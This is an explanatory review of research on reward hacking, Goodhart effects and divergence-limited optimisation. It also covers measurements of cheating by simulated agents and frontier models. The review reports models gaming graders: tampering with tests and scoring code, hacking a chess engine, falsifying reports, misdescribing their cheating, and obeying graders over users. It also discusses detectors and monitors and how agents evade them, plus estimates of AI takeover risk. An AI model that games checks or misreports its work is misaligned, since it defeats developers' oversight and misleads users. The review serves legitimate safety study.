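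Suppose an agent wants to raise its average proxy reward by 10 by exploiting answers that the reward model overrates. It can give answers overrated by at least 1,000 in 1% of cases, or by at least 100,000 in 0.01% of cases. How far it must move from the base policy depends on how often that policy already produces such answers. In the table, the chance that the reward model overrates one of the base policy's answers by at least t is 1/t² for the heavy tail and e^−t for the light one.

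| Size of error exploited | How often | Cost with a heavy tail | Cost with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10 nats |

If the errors have a heavy tail, an agent can achieve any average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the base policy by exploiting larger and rarer errors. It behaves like the base policy almost all the time, so it is no more useful to people than it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They use "catastrophic" to mean that optimisation achieves nothing useful, which is much milder than the catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues describe.

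If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the true utility grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the errors probably aren't independent in practice. They also found that the tails of the errors matter for an optimiser that accepts any outcome above a threshold on the proxy, much as a quantiliser does. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually brings the true utility back to its starting average.

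They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail their scores have. The scores of random text and of text written by a language model mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score unusually highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above average, but the base policy was so unlikely to write it that a policy using it 1% of the time would have diverged from the base policy by 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02.

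These results are reassuring about those two models, but the tails of a reward are only indirect evidence about the tails of its errors. Future rewards may also be based on quantities such as money earned or users gained, which often have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues recommend rewards that are bounded or light-tailed, which would rule out this kind of failure.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

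A bounded reward does not help if the base policy allows the wrong behaviour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that stay close to a Bayesian imitator, a model that predicts what trusted people would do next from their past actions. These people need to be trusted only to avoid the particular outcomes that the designers fear.

A calibrated imitator can't be certain that these people would never take a particular action. If it has watched an engineer make 1,000 decisions without loosening the thresholds, it should still give loosening a probability of perhaps one in 1,000. That does no harm as long as the imitator only predicts what the engineer would do or samples its actions from those predictions. But a capable optimiser looks for the unlikely actions that are most useful for its goal and makes them more likely.

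An agent can therefore be close to the imitator but far from the person it imitates. Suppose the engineer would never loosen the thresholds, the imitator gives loosening a 1% chance, and the agent does it 5% of the time. The agent's divergence from the imitator is only 0.06 bits, and the engineer's is 0.01 bits. But the agent's divergence from the engineer is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something she never would. Ordinary distances can't behave like this, since two points that are both close to a third must be close to each other. Training doesn't solve the problem, because it penalises an imitator heavily for failing to predict what people did, but only slightly for giving a little probability to things they never do.

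Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. If the base policy perfectly copied a person who would never take a disastrous action, a limit on KL divergence would rule that action out completely, but an agent with a 1% limit on total variation distance could still give it almost 1% probability.

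The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns new situations. It assumes that the imitator weights its hypotheses by simplicity, as AIXI does. Let E be any event that has never happened before. Once it happens, there is a policy that gets as close as one likes to the highest possible expected score, with a divergence from the imitator, in bits, of less than

K(goal) + K(E) + K(target) + d

As in Kosoy's formula, K is the length of the shortest program. Here that program computes the agent's goal, recognises the event or produces the target. The target is the score the policy aims for multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The policy uses the target to decide when it can stop searching for a better plan. The constant d covers the code for the search and is small.

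The proof starts from any hypothesis about the person, such as "she always repairs the equipment". It then adds a second hypothesis, "she always repairs the equipment until E happens, and after that she does whatever maximises the agent's score". The program for the second hypothesis is slightly longer. If it needs 30 extra bits, its prior weight is about a billionth of the original's. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until E happens, so watching the person before then cannot change this ratio. The trap in AIXI's dogmatic prior persists for a similar reason.

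Every hypothesis about the person has a variant like this. When E finally happens, the variants together still have at least about a billionth of the imitator's total weight, and they all predict that the person will now maximise the score. Switching to maximising the score therefore adds at most 30 bits in total to the agent's divergence from the imitator, however long the agent continues. Before E, the agent can imitate people perfectly, which adds no divergence. If its designers allow an average of 0.01 bits per action, it can use a total of 30 bits over a lifetime of 3,000 actions, which is enough for the switch.

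Giving the imitator more data hardly helps. The length of time it has watched people affects the bound only because simple events tend to happen early, so the simplest events that have never happened become more complex over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event that hasn't happened yet, such as reaching that time step. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

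The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it or that a high score would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues rely on other work to argue for the harm, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's finding that an optimiser sacrifices whatever its proxy leaves out. The theorem also requires an agent competent enough to plan almost perfectly once E has happened.

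Real imitators are often more confident than the ideal one. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks became more confident in situations unlike any the expert had shown them, when they should have become less confident. A KL penalty then pulled the robot strongly towards the networks' bad guesses, which made learning slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this by using a different kind of imitator that became less certain in situations further from the demonstrations, and their robots learned much better.

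A well-calibrated behaviour prior thus gives an agent more freedom in new situations. A robot with the right goal needs that freedom to improve on the expert's examples. But if an agent has the wrong goal, the prior stops constraining it in the situations where people have the least experience of what it might do.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an open language model, using the version trained only to predict text. An agent built on it played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. The agent was rewarded for positive replies from the student, which a small model scored for sentiment between 0 and 1. The agent's starting policy was Mixtral's prediction of what a teacher would write.

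The researchers first tried the usual constant KL penalty per token (a word or piece of a word), but couldn't find a weight that worked. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The researchers then built a limit into the agent, so that its total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

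With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget in its first few turns. After that, staying silent used almost none, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less consistently.

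GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and chose the better teacher. It chose the optimised teacher over the base model in 15.3% of comparisons with the 10-nat budget and 11.3% with the 20-nat budget. In direct comparisons between the two optimised teachers, it chose the 20-nat one only 17.7% of the time, so the larger budget produced the worse teacher.

A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to adopt behaviour that the base policy shows in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in even that share of real conversations repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral's model of them. Their doubt is an informed guess, because they did not measure how often such conversations occur in Mixtral's training data.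 Mixtral may have learned to produce silence from the many broken or empty transcripts on the internet.

When conversations were twice as long but the total divergence budget was the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and increased with 20. The average divergence per token had halved, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

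They acknowledge that neither Mixtral nor the training was strong enough to show the failure that the theorem describes, and that the result was bad but not catastrophic. The theorem also assumes that high-scoring policies are simple because they maximise a simple goal. The experiment did not test this assumption, because silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment did show that an agent can use a modest budget to switch to a simple pattern that its base policy has not ruled out. Heavy-tailed errors can't explain this result, because no reply could score more than 1.

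### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the trusted person by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined probability of that model and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

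Suppose it has two models of an engineer, with A at 90% and B at 10%, and α is 0.05, so it keeps both.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Inspect | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Loosen the thresholds | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | – | 0.20 |

The Bayesian imitator assigns a 1% probability to loosening the thresholds, which an optimiser could increase. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability because model A gives no chance that the engineer would do it.

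As long as the correct model of the person is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent within 10 bits of the imitator is then also within 10 bits of the person, and it cannot do anything the person would never do. This holds however capable the agent is and however wrong its goal is. The chance that the correct model ever drops out of the set is below 1% if α is less than a hundredth of that model's prior probability.

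Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't suit them. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit. They also proved that the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often. The decline can be slow, since the proof allows a probability of about 1% after a million steps.

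The proposal has several drawbacks. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator for a realistic task, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it with a language model. Training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them gives an action might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. Designers also don't know the correct model's prior probability, so they have to choose a very small α, which keeps more models in the set and makes the imitator ask for help more often. In the worst case, the models' predictions differ so much that the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, and the agent can do nothing without help.

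Staying close to human behaviour also limits what an agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. The method does not protect against harmful actions that the trusted person occasionally takes. If the engineer really does loosen the thresholds in one decision out of 10,000, an agent with a budget of 13.3 bits can still loosen them with certainty in one of its decisions.

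### Limits on the search and on the score

The safeguards so far need someone to choose a limit, whether q, β or a KL budget. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance where to set it. They draw on mathematical work that compares the tails of the proxy's error and the true objective. If the true objective has the heavier tail, more optimisation keeps helping (benign Goodhart). As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation first becomes useless (weak Goodhart) and then harmful (strong Goodhart), and in some cases the expected true value falls without limit.

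Developers can't write down the true objective of a general-purpose AI system, so they can't measure the tail of the error. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should set a firm limit on how strongly they optimise such systems, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting model size. Maier and colleagues regard strong Goodhart as a plausible default, but the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions and do not show which describes a real system. Limiting model size would also reduce useful abilities, and in Gao and colleagues' comparison the smaller policy was no safer than the larger one.

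The breaking point may be easier to find where people can check answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tests this for best-of-n sampling, partly on mathematics problems with known solutions. On one part of the data, the method checks how good the reward model's top four answers really are. If they fall short, it uses the same part to choose a cap on n, which the researchers then evaluate on the rest. This measures the tail of the error directly, but only for tasks similar to those the researchers can check.

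Another approach corrects the score instead of limiting the search. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n sampling can move away from the base policy, but a separately trained function makes the reward estimates more pessimistic. The researchers trained this function only on school-level mathematics problems, then tested it on harder mathematics and on unrelated reasoning tasks. This is a demanding test, because a correction is most valuable for kinds of answers its designers didn't anticipate.

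Gans suggests training a model only to make calibrated predictions, then applying a separate decision rule that contains the preferences. He shows that training preferences into the model can make it treat different cases alike, and no later rule can recover the lost distinction. A separate rule is also easier to change when its objective turns out to be wrong. But people have to apply the rule well, and Gans finds that building preferences into the model can be better if detailed predictions take too much effort to use.

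Developers can also restrict how far a model's behaviour can move by optimising only its prompt and leaving its parameters unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates how the true reward can still fall, using a calculation for an imaginary model with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. With one proxy, a limited change of this kind raises the true reward to 0.60. With another proxy, which badly overrates an output within easy reach of the base policy, the same kind of change lowers the true reward to 0.04 while the proxy reward reaches 0.87.

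## Simulated agents of rising ability given flawed rewards

The calculations so far treat optimising power as a number that rises smoothly, such as k or a divergence budget. Real agents grow stronger through larger networks, longer training and better sensors, which may not all have the same effect on an agent with a flawed goal. In an early controlled test, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different ability on the same flawed reward and then scored them on the true objective.

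### Four simulators and nine flawed rewards

Each agent trained by reinforcement learning in one of four simulators. The traffic agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. The COVID agent raises, lowers or maintains restrictions every day in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. Another agent flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The glucose agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.

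Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies with three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions. An ontological error replaces the quantity that matters with a different one, such as average speed instead of commute time. A scope error measures too small an area. For example, if a city monitors speeds only on its highways, congestion may move to the local streets.

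The researchers then varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
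| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighted | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

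The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. It fell with only one of the four misweighted proxies, but with four of the other five. In the Riverraid case with a penalty for shooting, greater ability mostly helped. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.

Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the glucose simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and counted the safer treatment as worse because it cost more overall, a judgment many patients would disagree with. Two later studies using the same simulator, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and *Repairing Reward Functions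 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), treat the patient's health as the true objective. In the COVID simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the public may resent restrictions when few people are visibly ill.

### The car that never merges

One of the traffic cases is a clearer failure. The agent controls some of the cars that have to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The designers want a short average commute, but the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Large networks learned to keep their cars stopped on the ramp.

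Suppose there are 20 cars on a 3-kilometre route and the agent controls one of them. If it merges, every car averages 25 metres per second and finishes the route in 120 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 cars average 30 metres per second and finish in 100 seconds. The average speed of all 20 cars rises from 25 to 28.5 metres per second, counting the stopped car as zero. But if that car waits for half an hour, the average commute rises from 120 to 185 seconds.

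Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards across 30 runs of the same agent, once very early in training and once when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower for the fully trained agents but usually still strongly positive, even where reward hacking occurred. Only one of the tested proxies, which replaced commute time with speed, had a negative correlation. A designer who checked a proxy against the behaviour of a weak agent would therefore usually have approved it.

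### Competence and information

Pan and colleagues varied three other abilities, each in one simulator:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, both rewards rose at first. With more training, the true reward then fell.
- **Precision of action.** In traffic, the researchers rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.
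- **Quality of observation.** In the COVID simulator, they raised the share of people who received random tests. The true reward tended to fall slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy reward.

The Riverraid proxy had caused no harm in the first experiment when only network size varied. A proxy that is harmless with larger networks may still cause harm with longer training.

The results for network size and training time are direct evidence about competence, because the agents got better at their own goal and worse at the designers'. The other two results are harder to interpret, because an agent whose proxy reward stays the same has not become more competent in the sense used here. Perhaps many policies earn about the same proxy reward but differ in what the proxy ignores, and finer control or better data moves the agent from one of these policies to another. With more tests, for example,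 the COVID agent might detect an outbreak sooner and impose restrictions before the public sees any reason for them.

More testing is the closest the study comes to improving the agent's beliefs, but it changed what the agent saw each day, not its prior beliefs about how infections spread or what restrictions do. The agents learned from the proxy reward alone and had no prior over preferences that the study could vary. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that competence can worsen the effect of a flawed reward, but only a weak hint that information can.

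*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) is a theoretical study of the quality of an agent's beliefs. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment, as happened with the outage agent that had the correct goal but false beliefs. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when an agent chooses from a large set of policies. It also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a milder form of the problem.

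### Sudden shifts and attempts to detect them

In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. As its network grew, the traffic agent switched from merging to parking rather than gradually merging less often, so the smaller networks' results would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends from weaker agents is not enough to ensure safety.

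*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) takes one response, which is to look for proxies that no policy can exploit, since nobody can predict which policy training will produce. *Correlated Proxies* objects that this standard is too restrictive, because in general only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect the shifts instead. They chose a small or medium-sized network that behaved acceptably as the trusted policy. Their detectors ran a new agent and repeatedly compared its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They treated the new agent as suspicious if the difference was large.

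They tested three detectors on five tasks, each with 10 to 23 agents. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. For the agents that parked on the ramp, the two detectors that averaged the difference over a run scored 53% and 55%. The third detector, which used the range of the differences, scored 71% there and 88% on the COVID task, but only 57% on the traffic task with an error of scope. Someone using these detectors would need to know in advance which one suited the failure. The scores are also imprecise, because one task had only seven problematic agents and three acceptable ones.

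These detectors share a weakness with divergence penalties, since an agent can differ from the trusted policy because it is better. Pan and colleagues add that if designers put a detector into the training objective, the agent will optimise against it too.

### Larger language models under the same flawed reward

Experiments on language models in 2026 only partly confirm the pattern for size. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite pattern. They trained a vision-language model, in four sizes, to decide whether to answer or refuse questions that might be unsafe. The reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. They then used a much larger model to judge which responses were reward hacking.

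| Parameters | Hacking with the form-only reward | Hacking with a reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

However, the form-only reward was unsafe even for the largest model. The judge rated 54.9% of that model's responses as worse than its responses before reinforcement learning.

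Model size made almost no difference to how much models exploited a weak grader in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The models answered medical questions, and an AI grader scored the answers against a checklist. At regular intervals during training, the researchers had three stronger AI judges review the checklist items for which a model had just started to get credit. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the judges unanimously rejected 39% of these items early in training and 65% at the end. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. With a stronger grader, the share for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed between 15% and 21%.

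The evidence on training time agrees better with Pan and colleagues. On a separate medical test, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a much steeper fall in a small experiment with a flawed automatic checker. During training on 320 responses, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

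*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) showed that larger models can do more or less harm than smaller ones, depending on the task. The study used 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded the models for telling them what they wanted to hear, even if it was harmful. The researchers measured how much worse the models treated these users than the others. When the model played a therapist, larger models did less harm, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. When it was a general adviser or answered political questions, larger models did more harm, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72, respectively.

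The therapist's prompt described the susceptible users as vulnerable, while in the other two settings the model had to infer their vulnerability from their writing. Eshuijs and colleagues made the adviser setting more like the therapist one in steps. They cast the model as a therapist, then described the users' vulnerability, and finally removed the differences in writing style. The correlation came close to the therapist result only after the last change. Larger models appear to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at identifying users who want flattery.

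Two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training did about as much harm in the therapist setting as the smallest chat models. The protection therefore came from safety training, which shapes the behaviour prior, and not from size alone. This may explain much of the disagreement with the 2022 results, because Pan and colleagues' agents had no such training, whereas a larger chat model may also start with a better prior. Models could also earn a high reward in the therapist setting with safe answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that comparisons between released models don't separate size from training and prompting, which makes them even harder to interpret.

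### What the model already tends to do

Small changes to the behaviour prior can matter more than a model's size. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them either find the answer or tamper with the files that defined and tested it. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. After the same reinforcement learning, one model with 7 billion parameters cheated on 96% of puzzles. Another with 8 billion almost never cheated, and two with 3 and 4 billion cheated on fewer than 20%. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept the 7-billion-parameter model's cheating near zero.

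In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) varied the behaviour prior by measured amounts. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against AI judges that sometimes accept an empty answer, such as a single bracket. To predict which trick the model would exploit first, they multiplied how often it already produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. In a training step with 256 responses, a trick that makes up 4% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time earns about six rewards on average, while one that makes up 0.3% and is accepted 90% of the time earns fewer than one.

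The trick with the highest product came first in all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited the judge, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The delay before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to the product, so halving a trick's starting frequency about doubled the delay. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only answer in its group that the judge accepts, so training reinforces it strongly.

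Changing a model's beliefs about cheating seems to do less. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then trained it on coding problems with exploitable tests. The documents were meant to keep the model from becoming misaligned in other ways as it learned to cheat on tests, but they did not. The belief concerns what developers find acceptable, so the experiment is closer to a test of a preference prior than of a world prior.

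### Forecasts from smaller models

Pan and colleagues' doubts about extrapolation now need some qualification. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) fitted a simple simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when at least half of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers would be hacks. Across eight training set-ups, the predicted median time was off by an average of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model.

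The simulator needs samples of the larger model's behaviour before training, and its categories cover only hacks that the researchers already know how to detect, so it would not have revealed the parked car. The starting rate of hacking was also a poor guide by itself, since some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach the halfway point.

Some failures are not visible at the start of training. In the therapist setting, Eshuijs and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model initially treated both groups of users alike. Halfway through training its harm rose sharply, and it ended up worse than the two smallest models in its family. Lyu and colleagues' method can miss later changes because it predicts only the first trick. In three of four runs designed so that the more common trick fooled the judge less often, the rarer trick had become dominant by the end of training.

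## Cheating and rule-breaking in successive frontier models

Since 2025, several groups have counted how often frontier models, the most capable released models, cheat or break rules. Unlike the experiments with simulated agents, comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of ability, but they cover the models people use. Both a model's behaviour prior and its world prior affect the counts, because the world prior includes what the model knows about tests and the people who run them.

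### Three sources of added risk

Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. Its paper *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* splits the expected rise in risk into three parts. One is the chance that a model becomes misaligned enough to deceive its developers and work against them. The author expects this chance to grow because more capable models can do more reasoning that nobody can read, and because more of their ability will probably come from long stretches of reinforcement learning.

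The risk also depends on how much access models have. When the essay appeared, companies gave models little high-stakes work and checked most of the results. The author expects companies to let better models run large projects alone, because that will be very productive. Finally, the risk depends on what a model could achieve if it did work against people, from quietly sabotaging safety research to escaping its developers' control and, at the extreme, taking over.

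Expected harm is roughly the product of how often a model misbehaves, how many chances it has and how much damage it does each time. Suppose a new model breaks rules a tenth as often as the last one, but companies give it 20 times as many tasks and each violation does three times as much damage. The expected harm is then six times as high, even though tests of how often the model breaks rules would show an improvement.

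The author roughly guesses that AIs speeding up AI research and development threefold would pose a total risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The guess rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AIs that can do all the research without people. These figures assume that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. They are personal judgements made without a calculation, and the author calls them very uncertain.

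The author also expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before most of the danger arrives, because a misaligned model with little access can't do much. Nearly all public measurements are of how often models misbehave, usually in ways much milder than plotting against their developers.

### Signs of a rise

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told models to win against a powerful chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs, while the later o3 hacked it in 88%. The study shows how the models behave when they have almost no chance of winning fairly. It is also hard to infer a trend from two models made by one company.

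The evaluation group METR saw similar behaviour in its own tests of programming and AI research. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how the newest models tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, and often succeeded. METR had tried the tasks on people beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear.

Clearer instructions did little to stop reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reports the results of an experiment in which METR reworded its request. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original wording, 80% when METR asked for no cheating, and 95% when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. METR had stated what it wanted, so a poor preference prior can't easily explain the cheating.

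A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. Rogero notes that METR therefore did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

### Training a model to follow its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores a model's work, such as a reward model in training or a program that marks a test. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

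Reward-seeking is usually hard to see, because a model that writes good code for the grader behaves like one that writes it for the user. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, therefore set the two against each other. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. The documents for one copy implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact alternative to a loop in the Python programming language, and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy implied the reverse. The researchers then calculated

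grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Both copies learn what the authority wants (part of the preference prior) and what the grader rewards (a fact about the world). The gap shows which of these beliefs guides the model's behaviour.

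Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small.

The same change affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish its task only by using it. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early version behaved much the same whatever it believed about the grader, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty.

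The researchers also checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and the trained model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second model, which had learned a weaker tendency to cheat.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change whose wishes a model acts on. It is weaker evidence about the effect of competence, because the later versions were more capable but had also had much more practice at satisfying graders. None of the versions had received safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The result supports Redwood Research's concern about where future models will get their ability. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers expand reinforcement learning.

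### Rates that don't follow ability

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill. Models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment without leaving the permitted area or breaking the stated rules. An AI monitor read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model cheated some of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, each from 475 runs. These are minimum estimates because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

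| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance could easily move each figure by 2 or 3 points. The three OpenAI models are therefore too close to rank, although the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real. UK AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased and concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model. It also warned that the consequences could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

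Asking the models was not a reliable way to find out whether they had cheated. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes claimed that the rules allowed it. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

The wording of a test's prompt can affect the cheating rate more than the choice of model does. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and checked all 1,518 runs individually. The cheating rate was 33.0% when the prompt gave no instructions about cheating and 8.5% when it listed banned behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. That drop is about four times the largest difference in UK AISI's table. But the instructions made four models cheat more, and some of the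 remaining cheating shifted from searching the internet to probing the test's own systems.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how carefully researchers check. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of apparent successes under the ordinary prompt, whereas an earlier audit of successful runs had found it in 3.4%. A year-to-year rise in reported cheating may therefore partly reflect closer checking.

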